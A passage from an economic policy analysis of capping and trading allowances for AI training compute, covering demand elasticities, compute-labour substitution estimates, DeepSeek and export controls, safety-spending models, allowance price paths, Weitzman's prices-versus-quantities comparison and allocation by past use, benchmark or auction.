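| 9 | 0.1 | 7% | $16.63 |

When k is small, the developer spends almost the same amount on compute whatever the price. At k = 0.05, doubling the price raises its total spending by only about 3 per cent, so it buys roughly half as much compute. When k is large, even a small cut in compute makes the model much worse, so the developer pays almost any price to avoid one.

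These figures follow from the assumed shape of the error term, not from data on developers' behaviour. The formula gives an elasticity below 1 for every positive k, so it cannot reproduce the one cloud-computing estimate above 1. It also treats each reduction in error as worth a fixed amount of money, although a small reduction might be worth billions if it let a model do a new kind of job.

The model also leaves out rivalry. A developer that expects its competitors to keep training may buy allowances that are too expensive according to the formula, because it would lose customers if it fell behind. If it expects everyone to cut back together, it may give up training more readily than the formula predicts.

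The model also leaves out the time a developer needs to change x. A real developer may have a half-finished training run, a contract for its chips and no tested alternative, so the formula is better suited to planning next year's training than next week's.

The model also takes the allowance price as given. In a real market, the price would rise until total demand matched the cap, and each developer's demand would depend on what the others did.

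If a new training method makes each FLOP as effective as 2.5 were before, the error term in the formula becomes (2.5x)^(−k). With k = 0.05, the developer then uses only about 4 per cent fewer FLOP and gets nearly all the benefit as a better model. On these assumptions, a year of rapid progress in training methods would hardly reduce the demand for allowances.

### Researchers in place of compute

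A researcher can often save compute by thinking longer before running an experiment. She might choose the tests more carefully or try an idea on a small model first. How far developers would do this depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, usually written σ. If developers keep their costs down,

research compute per researcher ∝ (wage / price of compute)^σ

With σ above 1, the two are good substitutes. With σ at zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute whatever it costs.

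Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up their own progress without more chips. Their data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. (The years they list for the four companies add up to only 25.)

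The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, has been estimated in two ways. The first measures compute as the total FLOP available for research. It gives a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour very good substitutes. The second uses the number of tests a developer can run near the size of the largest models. When frontier runs become 100 times larger, a test at a thousandth of that size also needs 100 times more compute. This method gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

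If compute became 50 per cent more expensive relative to labour, compute per researcher would fall by 1 − 1.5^(−2.58), or about 65 per cent, in the compute version and not at all in the experiments version. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right.

| Data used | σ, compute version | Fall in compute per researcher | σ, experiments version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | 65% | −0.10 |
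| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 45% | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | 61% | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | 30% | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar to their main results. That description fits the compute version less well, since its estimate of 0.89 is below 1 and would make compute and labour weak complements.

Their weakest data are on research compute. They had a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This weakens the experiments version most, because a fixed ratio also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a developer can run, which is one of the two inputs whose substitution they want to measure.

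The assumption also makes this version fit the data almost automatically. It sets research compute per researcher equal to training compute divided by staff, times a constant, and the regression then uses training compute to explain the result. The regression accounts for 98 per cent of the variation, but much of that comes from having training compute on both sides of the equation.

The one-third ratio may be wrong even for OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. That would make research compute nine times training compute, although the two sources may define the terms differently. A different ratio would not change the estimates of σ if it had stayed constant for the whole decade, but both estimates could be badly wrong if experiments took a growing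 share of compute over those years.

The other figures are rough too. Headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Investors also gave these companies much more money while compute was getting cheaper, so compute per researcher would probably have risen even at constant prices. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

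Tadepalli instead takes a value of 0.61 from an existing economic model of AI automation and allows a range from 0 to 0.83. At 0.61, compute per researcher would fall by about 22 per cent in the same example.

To see what σ means for the allowance price, a regulator needs the elasticity of demand for compute. A standard result in economics gives it as

(1 − s)σ + sη

where s is compute's share of research costs and η is the elasticity of demand for research itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models, so suppose s is two thirds. If η is 0.5, a guess, the elasticity is 1.19 with a σ of 2.58 and 0.33 with a σ of zero. At a $2 rent, a one-fifth cut would then need an allowance price of about $0.41 or $1.91 per chip-hour.

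This calculation assumes that developers can hire as many researchers as they want at current wages. They could not do this in the first months of a cap, and if they all tried, they would mostly bid up salaries. The $1.91 figure is therefore the better estimate of the short-run price, though the actual price could be higher.

AI systems may change this by supplying research labour without any hiring. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham and colleagues). A training cap would encourage more of this inference if it did not need allowances. However, it would still use chips, and developers would still need to test the results of faster coding. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025, so their data cannot be used to estimate the size of this effect.

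Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could get better evidence by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, though this would be expensive. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

### DeepSeek under export controls

Bornstein and Bedi present DeepSeek as a case of scarcity leading to efficiency. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules over the next two years. By their account, DeepSeek then matched leading models at a fraction of the training and inference cost. It did so partly by using mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, and partly by compressing the information a model stores while it processes text.

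The case fits induced innovation, in which a scarce input leads companies to invent ways of using less of it. But several other explanations also fit, and Bornstein and Bedi do not test them.

DeepSeek's models would have been cheaper to train than earlier ones even without export controls. If training efficiency triples every year, a developer that matches a rival's model 18 months later needs only about a fifth of the compute. The basic idea of mixture-of-experts also predates the controls, as Google researchers described a very large model of this kind, GShard, in 2020.

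DeepSeek may also have distilled OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleges. If so, part of its saving came from work that OpenAI had already paid for. This would show that scarcity encourages copying, which matters for an allowance scheme but is not the same as inventing better methods.

Low published compute figures for final training runs can also be misleading, because a developer may have tried many designs first and used several times as much compute in total. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that both OpenAI and Chinese companies use most of their research compute outside final training runs.

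Finally, companies want efficient models even when they can buy as many chips as they like. Bornstein and Bedi themselves report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, partly, they say, to save on electricity and water.

A fair test would compare how fast Chinese and American developers became more efficient before and after the export controls of October 2022. If Chinese developers improved no faster than American ones beforehand but clearly faster afterwards, the controls would be a likely cause. Whitfill and Wu's data don't allow this comparison because their DeepSeek figures start in 2023.

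Even clear evidence from DeepSeek would not apply directly to allowances. Export controls restricted the hardware for both training and inference, so DeepSeek had good reason to save on both. Its compression method mainly saves memory when a model answers queries, and a price on training FLOP would give developers little reason to pursue that saving. A developer short of allowances can also buy more from a rival, whereas DeepSeek could not legally buy the best chips at any price.

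The case is still evidence against the most pessimistic view, that developers can do nothing to replace compute, because DeepSeek stayed close to the frontier with limited access to advanced chips. It does not show how much of DeepSeek's efficiency came from the controls, so it cannot be used to estimate an elasticity.

### How compute prices affect spending on safety

Developers also use compute to make their models safer, and a higher price might lead them to cut that work. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this choice, with competing developers who buy compute at the same price and split it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning the race, while more safety reduces the risk of a disaster that harms everyone.

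Performance and safety depend on compute as follows:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

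When the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a price rise makes a developer halve both kinds of compute. This multiplies its odds of safety by 0.5^(0.5 − 0.5θ). If the odds were 9 to 1 and θ is 2, they improve to about 12.7 to 1, because the weaker model is much easier to control. If θ is 0.5, they worsen to about 7.6 to 1, because the loss of safety work outweighs the gain in ease of control.

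Nobody appears to have measured θ for frontier models, so a regulator can use the result to decide what to find out, but not to predict what a price would do. Jensen and colleagues also checked their claims by computer for a limited set of values instead of proving them. The developers in their model decide only once, cannot enter or leave the race, and use no input except compute.

In their model, performance and safety compute have the same price, but an allowance scheme would add a cost only to covered training. Many safety tests involve running a finished AI model and studying its answers, which is inference. If these tests needed no allowances, they would become cheaper relative to performance work, and developers would have more reason to run them. Safety work that involves training would become more expensive.

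Jensen and colleagues also found that subsidising one developer with a large enough discount makes disaster extremely unlikely, because the developer's rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. This holds only if the prize for winning is fixed. If a better model is itself worth more, the favoured developer may keep spending on performance.

The effects of small discounts are less predictable. When performance makes safety much harder to achieve, helping the more productive developer is usually better than helping its weaker rival, because closer competition leads both to neglect safety. A regulator that gives cheaper allowances to a developer only slightly more cautious than its rivals can increase the risk, since the others may take more chances to keep up.

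Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. It suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Christoph's risk multiplier is one such scheme.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where extra compute for safety should come from. In his model, a single developer initially devotes 50 per cent of its compute to research on stronger models, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to serving customers. Progress depends on the square root of research compute, so cutting that compute by a fifth slows progress by only about 11 per cent.

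Taking the extra compute from customers does not change when new models arrive. Taking it from research on stronger models gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that research would eventually free up. Gan finds that research is the cheaper source if customers would have less than 63.5 per cent of all compute once development finished, and that customers are the cheaper source above that level.

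In Gan's main example, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The inputs are judgements about risk taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model requires the developer to put the compute into safety research, whereas under a training cap, a developer that cut its training could use all the freed chips to serve customers.

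## Setting the cap and forecasting the allowance price

A developer can move chips to other work within days, but needs months to change its training methods and years to change how much hardware it has. The allowance price therefore depends on how long a cap has been in force as well as how strict it is. A small model with purely illustrative numbers can show how much difference this makes.

The hardware stock supplies 100 units of compute a year. Each unit rents for 1, which is just enough to make new chips worth building. Training uses 60 units and other work, mostly inference, uses 40. The regulator then caps training at 45 units, which cuts it by a quarter.

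### From the first weeks to the long run

The stock of chips cannot change in the first weeks. Owners keep every chip running, because the rent would have to fall by about four fifths before it stopped covering electricity and repairs. Other work therefore has to use the 55 units that training gives up.

Customers will use that much only if the rent falls. With an elasticity of 1, they use 40/r units at a rent of r, so

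40/r = 55, which gives r = 0.73.

Training has an elasticity of 0.5, so at a full price of p developers want 60/√p units. The cap allows them 45:

60/√p = 45, which gives p = (60/45)² = 1.78.

The last unit of training is worth 1.78 to developers. They pay 0.73 of that in rent, and competition for allowances pushes the allowance price up to the remaining 1.05.

A forecast that kept the rent at 1 would put the allowance price at 0.78, about a quarter too low. The error would be larger if inference customers responded less to price. With an elasticity of 0.5 for other work, the rent would fall to 0.53 and the allowance price would be 1.25.

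Some months later, developers have adopted methods that need less training compute, which raises their elasticity to 1. The last unit of training is now worth 60/45, or 1.33. The stock and the rent have not changed, so the allowance price falls to 0.61.

At a rent of 0.73, new chips do not earn back their cost, so owners stop replacing some of the chips they retire. The stock shrinks until the rent is back at 1. Other work then uses 40 units again, which makes the stock 85 units. The allowance price is 1.33 − 1, or 0.33.

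| Stage | Hardware stock | Rental price | Full price of training | Allowance price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 100 | 1 | 1 | None |
| First weeks | 100 | 0.73 | 1.78 | 1.05 |
| Training methods have adjusted | 100 | 0.73 | 1.33 | 0.61 |
| Building has slowed | 85 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

(Both elasticities are round figures close to the cloud-computing estimates and to the results of Bornstein and Bedi's formula.)

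The allowance price falls by more than two thirds even though the cap never changes. A falling price in the first few years is therefore not evidence that developers are evading the cap or that the regulator should tighten it.

### Who gains and who loses

The next table shows each group's gain or loss per year compared with having no cap, assuming developers have to buy all their allowances. It leaves out whatever the public gains from less training.

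| Group | First weeks | Methods adjusted | Building slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | −40.0 | −17.3 | −17.3 |
| Chip owners | −27.3 | −27.3 | 0 |
| Users of other compute | +12.7 | +12.7 | 0 |
| Whoever first holds the allowances | +47.3 | +27.3 | +15.0 |
| Total (rounded) | −7.3 | −4.5 | −2.3 |

In the first weeks, developers pay 0.78 more for each of the 45 units they still use, or 35 in total. They also lose 5 on the 15 units they give up, because the training they would have done on them was worth 20 and cost 15. Chip owners receive 0.73 instead of 1 for each of 100 units. Their lost income goes to inference customers, who get cheaper compute, and to whoever sells the allowances.

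The loss to the whole economy is small compared with the amounts transferred, so most of the political argument would be about who gets the 47.3. In an auction, it goes to the government. If developers receive the allowances for free, they gain 7.3 as a group in the first weeks, even though they train less.

A similar dispute has arisen over Plan A. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply from the scenario's writers, quotes a critic's charge that capping compute and robots creates "state-administered scarcity rents", and answers that the plan would significantly reduce AI companies' profits. Both claims can be true, because a binding cap always creates a scarcity rent, but an auction keeps that rent from going to the companies.

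The model leaves out chip makers' losses. It treats the long-run rent as just covering the cost of a new chip, so nobody loses money when a chip isn't built. But chip makers earn large margins and would lose them on every cancelled order.

### Growth in demand

The example so far assumes that demand doesn't grow, which is unrealistic for AI. If training demand at the original price rises fivefold, to 300 units, and the cap stays at 45, the full price in the long run is 300/45, or 6.67. With the rent at 1, the allowance price is 5.67, which is 17 times the earlier 0.33. The cap now cuts training by 85 per cent, up from a quarter. To keep the allowance price at 0.33, the regulator would have to raise the cap to 225.

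Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, partly because compute got cheaper, so demand at a constant price has grown more slowly. If the cost of a unit falls by 30 per cent in a year and the elasticity is 1, a fivefold rise in use corresponds to a 3.5-fold rise in demand at a constant price. Demand is then 210 units, the rent is 0.70 and the allowance price is 3.97.

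Even a cap that freezes training at today's level can be strict if demand is growing. Suppose demand for training and for other work both double in a year, to 120 and 80 units, and the industry has already built 200 units of hardware. If the regulator holds training at 60 units, other work has to absorb the remaining 140, and the rent falls to 0.57. The last unit of training is worth 2, so the allowance price is the difference, 1.43. This is higher than the price in the first weeks of the original cap, when training had to shrink.

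### When a cap is slack

With a cap of 70 and demand of 60, the allowance price is zero. Ten allowances go unused, and their holders undercut each other until the price reaches zero. Economists call such a cap slack. A cap is binding when developers would exceed it if allowances were free. The price cannot fall below zero, because anyone can throw an allowance away, so it stays at zero even though the formula gives 60/70 − 1, or −0.14.

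According to Christoph, regulators issued too many permits in the early years of the European Union's carbon market, prices crashed and critics declared the scheme dead, and regulators then tightened the cap.

Bornstein and Bedi's model cannot produce this outcome, because the allowance price is an input that is always above zero. In their simulations, a company can even gain from the scheme if its free allocation is large enough, because it can sell the surplus at a fixed price. Not all companies can gain this way at once, since somebody has to buy the allowances.

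A slack cap can still be a useful safeguard. If demand jumped from 60 to 300, the cap of 70 would bind and the long-run allowance price would rise from zero to 3.29. But a regulator could not tell from a price of zero whether the cap was a little too loose or ten times too loose.

A chip shortage can also make a cap slack. Suppose demand doubles as before, to 120 units for training and 80 for other work, but a shortage of memory chips keeps the hardware stock at 100. With elasticities of 1, the rent doubles to 2, and developers still use 60 units and other customers 40. A cap of 70 has no effect because developers use only 60 units at that rent, even though the cap is more than 40 per cent below the 120 they would use at the original rent.

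Once enough new chips arrive to bring the rent back to 1, the cap binds and the allowance price rises to 120/70 − 1, or 0.71. Developers then pay 1.71 for each unit of training, less than the 2 they paid during the shortage. A regulator that scrapped the scheme during the shortage because allowances were worthless would have ended it just before the cap began to limit training.

While chips are scarce, a cap also costs developers little or nothing, and it is already in place when supply recovers. SK Hynix expects memory chips to stay in short supply until the end of 2030, so a regulator might have several years to introduce the cap.

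### The value of a permit to install a chip

An allowance to train this year is worth only the value of that training minus the chip rent. A permit to install a chip, like the hardware permits in Plan A, gives its owner the rent for the chip's whole life, so its value depends on future rents.

On the earlier figures for Colossus 2, hardware that costs $32,200 earns about $85,000 over its life at a rent of $3 an hour, so a company would pay up to $53,000 for permission to install it. At the break-even rent of $1.32, the permit would be worth nothing. (Interest would reduce the first figure.)

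A permit can be expensive even when new hardware is barely profitable at today's rents. If a company has to use its permit this year and expects a rent of $1.32 for two years and $3 for the two after that, the hardware earns about $58,700 and the permit is worth about $26,500. The price also depends on whether companies believe the cap will last, because if the government repeals it, rivals can build freely and the high rents disappear.

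Suppliers may take some of this value. If permits are plentiful but chips are scarce, chip makers can charge more, and every extra $1,000 they charge makes the permit worth $1,000 less. The price of an installation permit is therefore a poor measure, on its own, of how much the cap restricts building, and the regulator would also need to watch chip prices.

Plan A's robot permits work the same way. If a robot lasts five years, a company that pays $200,000 for a permit must expect the robot to earn at least $40,000 a year above its other costs. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review of the scenario, predicts a price above $200,000 on the scenario's own assumptions.

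### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

In the long run, a regulator that knew every developer's costs could get the same result from a cap of 45 or a tax of 0.33. Growiec and colleagues' comparison between Plan A's permits and a tax would then hold exactly. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) asked which works better when the regulator does not know the costs and cannot change its choice for some time.

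Let c be the rate at which the cost of cutting one more unit of training rises as the cut gets larger, and let h be the rate at which the benefit of cutting one more unit falls. The regulator chooses the cut at which it expects the cost and benefit of one more unit to be equal. Cutting then costs u more per unit than the regulator expected.

Under a cap, developers make the planned cut anyway, which is now too large. Under a tax, they cut u/c less than planned, which is too small a cut. The best response would have been to cut u/(c + h) less. The loss from each mistake is

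cap: u² / (2(c + h))

tax: u²h² / (2c²(c + h))

Subtracting the second from the first and averaging over all possible errors gives Weitzman's main result, in which σ² is the variance of u:

average advantage of the tax = σ²(c − h) / (2c²)

The tax is better if c is larger than h, and the cap is better if h is larger. The table gives the losses when the error is 0.3.

| c | h | Loss under a cap | Loss under a tax |
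|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 2.01 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In the last row, costs rise very steeply and both losses are small. Weitzman's example is fixed capacity, where output hardly changes under either instrument.

One of Weitzman's arguments for prices does not apply to tradeable allowances. He finds that prices do better when there are many producers with unrelated costs, but his quotas are fixed for each producer. If producers can trade, those with low costs make more of the cuts, just as they would under a tax. Hsu's *Prices versus quantities* treats this sorting as common to price and quantity instruments.

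### Steep costs and uncertain harm

The choice of instrument may matter more in the first weeks of a compute cap than Weitzman's case of fixed capacity suggests, even though those weeks resemble it. The last row of the table assumes that the regulator's error stays at 0.3 however steep the costs are. But a compute regulator knows only how much developers train today and at what price, not their elasticity, so the less they can adjust, the larger its error may be.

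In the main model, the regulator expects an elasticity of 0.5 and an allowance price of 1.05. If the elasticity is actually 0.1, the cap of 45 produces an allowance price of 17.03 and costs the economy 69 a year instead of the expected 7. A tax of 1.05 would cost about 2, but training would fall only to 56. The cap is the better choice only if the extra 11 units of training under the tax would cause more than 67 in harm, or about 6 per unit, which is six times the normal cost of the compute.

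Nobody knows whether training does that much harm. In Weitzman's analysis, uncertainty about the harm makes both instruments perform worse by the same amount, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to prefer a cap. Two other features of the harm do affect the choice.

Harm may rise suddenly at some level of training, which would make h very large. Weitzman's examples are the amount of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. AI could have a similar threshold, but it would probably depend on the size of a single run, so it would support a limit on each run better than a cap on total compute.

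A breakthrough that makes a large training run more profitable could also make the resulting model more dangerous. Weitzman shows that this link between harm and the value of training favours a cap, since under a tax developers train more just when the regulator would want them to train less. Even a modest correlation can reverse the result in the table's first row, where the tax looks much better. If harm is as uncertain as cost, the cap becomes better once the correlation between them exceeds 0.375.

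This seems to be the best economic argument for a compute cap, but it depends on why demand grows. If developers want more compute because they have found many safe, profitable uses for small models, a cap would hold back training when there was least reason to.

Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, extended the rule to governments that each choose their own policy, and found that each should compare the slopes of its own costs and benefits. A country that would suffer only a tenth of a worldwide harm has an h a tenth as large, so it might prefer a tax where a joint regulator would prefer a cap. The result assumes that each government's uncertainties are independent of the others', which is doubtful for AI because a new training method would raise demand everywhere.

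### A cap, a tax or both

In the main model, a constant tax of 0.33 would also cut training to 45 units in the long run, but it would take much longer than the cap to do so.

| Stage | Allowance price with a cap of 45 | Training with a tax of 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks | 1.05 | 54.5 |
| Training methods have adjusted | 0.61 | 51.7 |
| Building has slowed | 0.33 | 45 |
| Training demand then rises fivefold | 5.67 | 225 |

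A tax disrupts developers less at the start because they cut only what they can cut cheaply. It is also easier to set up. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that tax offices can already assess, collect and audit payments, and that the US Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation. When the harm would be hard to reverse, they recommend charging for harmful production directly rather than charging customers. That favours taxing training over taxing inference if the danger lies in the model existing at all.

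The tax rate is hard to choose. Faivre and Cen accept that the harm done by an extra unit is often unknown, and that the probability and size of a catastrophe are speculative. They also warn that companies may treat a tax as a fee and carry on as before. A regulator setting a cap still has to measure harm to decide how much training is too much, but at least growth in demand cannot push training above the cap.

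Irwin and colleagues also object to FLOP taxes because a company that finds a way to produce the same text with half the FLOP pays half the tax, even though its AI replaces as much human work as before. This is a serious drawback if the tax is meant to replace lost income tax, but it matters less if the aim is to limit training.

A regulator could combine the two instruments by charging a tax of 0.33 from the start and capping training at 60, its present level. In the first weeks training would fall to 54.5, and the cap would have no effect. If demand later rose fivefold, the cap would hold training at 60. Developers would then pay 5 per unit: 1 in rent, 0.33 in tax and 3.67 for the allowance. The combination avoids the high price at the start but still limits growth. A price collar also mixes the two instruments, with the regulator issuing or withholding allowances to keep their price within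 a range.

Weitzman saw no theoretical reason to consider only pure prices and pure quantities. He left out schemes such as two-tier prices because simple instructions are easier for regulators to give and for companies to follow. A tax combined with a cap is hardly more complicated than a cap alone, so the combination looks like the better choice for compute.

Even a very small tax would provide money for inspection while the cap was slack. A tax of one cent per chip-hour on a million chips training for 90 per cent of the year would raise about $79 million. By comparison, the US standards agency NIST requested $73 million for its AI work in the 2027 financial year, according to Faivre and Cen.

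### Choosing a cap path

A regulator usually needs to announce caps several years ahead, because companies plan data centres that far in advance. It can start by forecasting how much developers would train without a cap. The forecast should separate growth in demand from the effect of cheaper compute, as in the example above. The regulator should then compare the forecast with the hardware that companies are building. If the forecast amount of training would need more chips than will exist, a cap based on it may be slack.

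Developers know the most about their own plans, but they have reason to exaggerate them because a higher forecast may lead to a looser cap. Weitzman expected producers to distort such information before a policy begins, whether the regulator sets a price or a quantity. Once the policy is running, a regulator that monitors developers can see what they actually do, so figures from the first year should be more reliable than anything developers report beforehand.

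The regulator then needs to base its target on its aim. If it wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities, it has to account for better training methods. At the 2.5-fold yearly gain that Tadepalli estimated, a constant cap of 45 units would let developers do the equivalent of about 112 units of today's training a year later. Holding the equivalent at 45 would require cutting the cap to 18. A regulator that only wants to delay the largest systems by a year or two could set a much higher cap.

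Politics will also affect the target. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that Democrats would demand strict limits on robots to protect jobs, while Republicans would want high limits to promote growth. It recommends leaving robots out of the first agreement and adding them a year or two later. A compute cap that covered only training would avoid that dispute.

The next choice is how much notice to give developers before the cap takes effect. If they have time to change both their methods and their hardware orders, the allowance price under the original cap would start at about 0.33 instead of 1.05. If they have time to change only their methods, it would start at 0.61. But training is uncapped during the notice period. If demand doubles every year, developers will use 60 units of compute in the first year of notice and 120 in the second, as much as a cap of 45 would allow in four years.

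Finally, the regulator should test the path against different assumptions. The next table uses a path that starts after two years' notice, with caps of 180, 270 and 405 units in the following three years. In the middle forecast, demand doubles every year from today's 60 units, so the first cap is a quarter below the expected 240. The rent stays at 1 throughout.

| Yearly growth in training demand | Elasticity | Price in first capped year | Second year | Third year |
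|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.5 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubling | 1 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.37 |
| Doubling | 0.5 | 0.78 | 2.16 | 4.62 |
| Tripling | 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Tripling | 0.5 | 8 | 35 | 143 |

The same caps could do nothing or make training many times more expensive, and errors in the growth forecast build up every year. At a price of 35, let alone 143, a government would come under great pressure to abandon the scheme. Fixing all three caps in advance would be unwise when the uncertainty is this wide.

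The regulator should fix the first cap and publish a range for later caps, with the dates on which it will choose within that range. Companies can then plan their data centres around the range. More frequent revisions would correct mistakes sooner but make that planning harder. The regulator should not base later caps on how much developers have recently trained, because developers could then loosen those caps by training more.

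## Distributing allowances and preventing hoarding

After setting the cap, the regulator has to decide who gets the allowances. In the previous section's model, the allowances were at first worth more than six times what the cap cost the economy. The regulator can auction them or give them away based on each developer's output or past compute use.

### Past use and benchmarks

Emissions regulators call allocation by past use "grandfathering". Each company receives

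A = γ × H

where H is its use in a baseline period and γ is a reduction factor below 1. To cut training from 60 units to 45, as in the previous section, γ has to be 0.75.

The benchmark formula is

A = O × B × C

where O is the company's output, B is the number of allowances per unit of output, and C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, that the regulator can vary by company. For a steelmaker, O is tonnes of steel and B is the carbon dioxide that an efficient plant releases per tonne. Bornstein and Bedi report that some schemes set B at 90 per cent of the industry average, while others base it on the most efficient tenth of producers.

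Training has no output as obvious as steel. Suppose the regulator counts the tokens each developer serves to customers, and all developers together served 500 trillion last year. To give out 45 units, the regulator must set B at 45/500, or 0.09 units per trillion tokens.

| | Large incumbent | Small entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute used last year | 24 | 1 |
| Tokens served (trillions) | 200 | 15 |
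| Allowances by past use | 18 | 0.75 |
| Allowances by benchmark | 18 | 1.35 |

The entrant does better under the benchmark because it serves more customers for each unit of training. But a developer still working on its first model has no past use and no customers, so it gets nothing under either formula. Under the benchmark, a company that serves huge numbers of cheap tokens from a small model would also receive allowances, even if it hardly trains.

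Bornstein and Bedi suggest an assistance factor below 1 for companies that use dirty power, break the rules or abuse a monopoly. A factor of 0.9 would reduce this incumbent's allowance by 1.8 units, while a factor of 2 would give the entrant another 1.35. If the regulator changes many of these factors, it has to adjust B to keep the total at 45.

If allowances are distributed by past use and developers know in advance which year will count, they will train more in that year. Each extra unit of compute would earn them 0.75 allowances in every later year. At the long-run price of 0.33, four years of those allowances would be worth 0.99, almost the whole rent of the unit. The regulator can avoid this by choosing a year that is already over, but the industry grows so fast that the figures will soon be out of date.

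### When using more compute earns more allowances

In Bornstein and Bedi's own scheme for inference, a company's output is the number of FLOP it uses, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per FLOP. If a company's own power use per FLOP is E, its allowances let it do

F = A/E = O × C × B/E

When C is 1, a company that exactly meets the benchmark may perform as many FLOP as it already does. If its use doubles, its allocation doubles too.

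Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and this to reduce total FLOP, but the formula doesn't support the second claim. If every company halves its power use per FLOP and the regulator halves the benchmark, B/E stays the same, and companies can do as many FLOP as before on half the electricity. Bornstein and Bedi also treat F as fixed in their proof that companies would compute less, which leaves out the reward for using more.

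The regulator could fix the total by rescaling B every year. Suppose a training cap of 45 units already binds. Developers used 45 units last year, so each gets one new allowance for every unit it used. If a small developer trains one more unit this year, it gets almost one more allowance next year and its rivals get fewer. If it values that future allowance at 90 per cent of today's price, its net cost of using an allowance is only a tenth of the price. Holding training at 45 units requires a net cost of 0.33, so the market price would have to be about 3.3.

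*The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (Hahn and Stavins, 2010) describes the same problem in emissions markets. Allocating allowances by recent output subsidises production, so the allowance price has to rise to meet the same target. A rescaled benchmark would also treat developers unequally. A developer with 40 per cent of all training would get back only 0.6 of an allowance per unit, because its own growth would lower B, so it would have more reason to cut training than a small rival would.

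### Free allowances or an auction

Bornstein and Bedi want free allowances so that companies do not move abroad. However, free allowances based on a fixed past year give a developer no reason to stay if it can leave and sell them. Hahn and Stavins make the related point that ordinary free allocation compensates shareholders without changing how companies behave. To keep developers in the country, the regulator has to make free allowances depend on continued training there. The European Union did something similar when it took unused allowances away from plants that closed. But the more the free allowances depend on continued training, the more they subsidise that training.

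An auction avoids this trade-off, though it does nothing to stop companies from leaving. It needs no baseline year or definition of output, and an entrant with no history can bid on the same terms as everyone else. It also shows early what allowances are worth. Hahn and Stavins cite research suggesting that the US government's auctions helped traders find the right price in the sulphur dioxide market, where brokers' average commission was below 2 per cent by 1996.

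The main obstacle to an auction is political, since developers would much rather get their allowances free. Legislators can also use free allowances to win colleagues' votes. In 1990, the US Senate gave extra sulphur allowances to Ohio power companies, which relied on high-sulphur coal, and this won the support of Ohio senator John Glenn.

Auctioning allowances seems better for compute than giving them away, because no baseline of past use would stay accurate for long. A regulator that needs developers' support could give away a shrinking share for the first few years, based on their use in a year that has already ended. The EU also moved towards auctions when its 2008 amendments required member states to auction about two thirds of their allowances.

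### Why the first allocation may not matter

In the first section's example, developers A and B each used 50 units and the regulator issued 80 allowances. Cutting one unit costs A $1 million and B $3 million. If the market is competitive and the price is $1 million, the final result is the same however the regulator divides the allowances.

| First allocation | Trade | Final use | Effect on A's cash |
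|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to each | A sells 10 | A 30, B 50 | Receives $10 million |
| All 80 to A | A sells 50 | A 30, B 50 | Receives $50 million |
| All 80 to B | B sells 30 | A 30, B 50 | Pays $30 million |

Using a free allowance still costs a developer the money it could have made by selling it. The developer therefore uses allowances only where they are worth at least the market price, no matter who owned them first.

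Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, proved that in competitive permit markets generally, the initial distribution of allowances doesn't affect the total cost of meeting the cap. Hahn and Stavins see this as a major reason why governments like cap-and-trade, because politicians can hand out allowances to win support without raising that cost.

There is some evidence from pollution markets that companies' initial allocations don't affect later outcomes. In a Los Angeles market for air pollution permits, the regulator had randomly assigned companies to two allocation cycles. Fowlie and Perloff used this to compare similar companies with different allocations and found no significant link between a company's initial allocation and its final one. A study of Spanish companies in the EU's carbon market found no effect of allocations on production.

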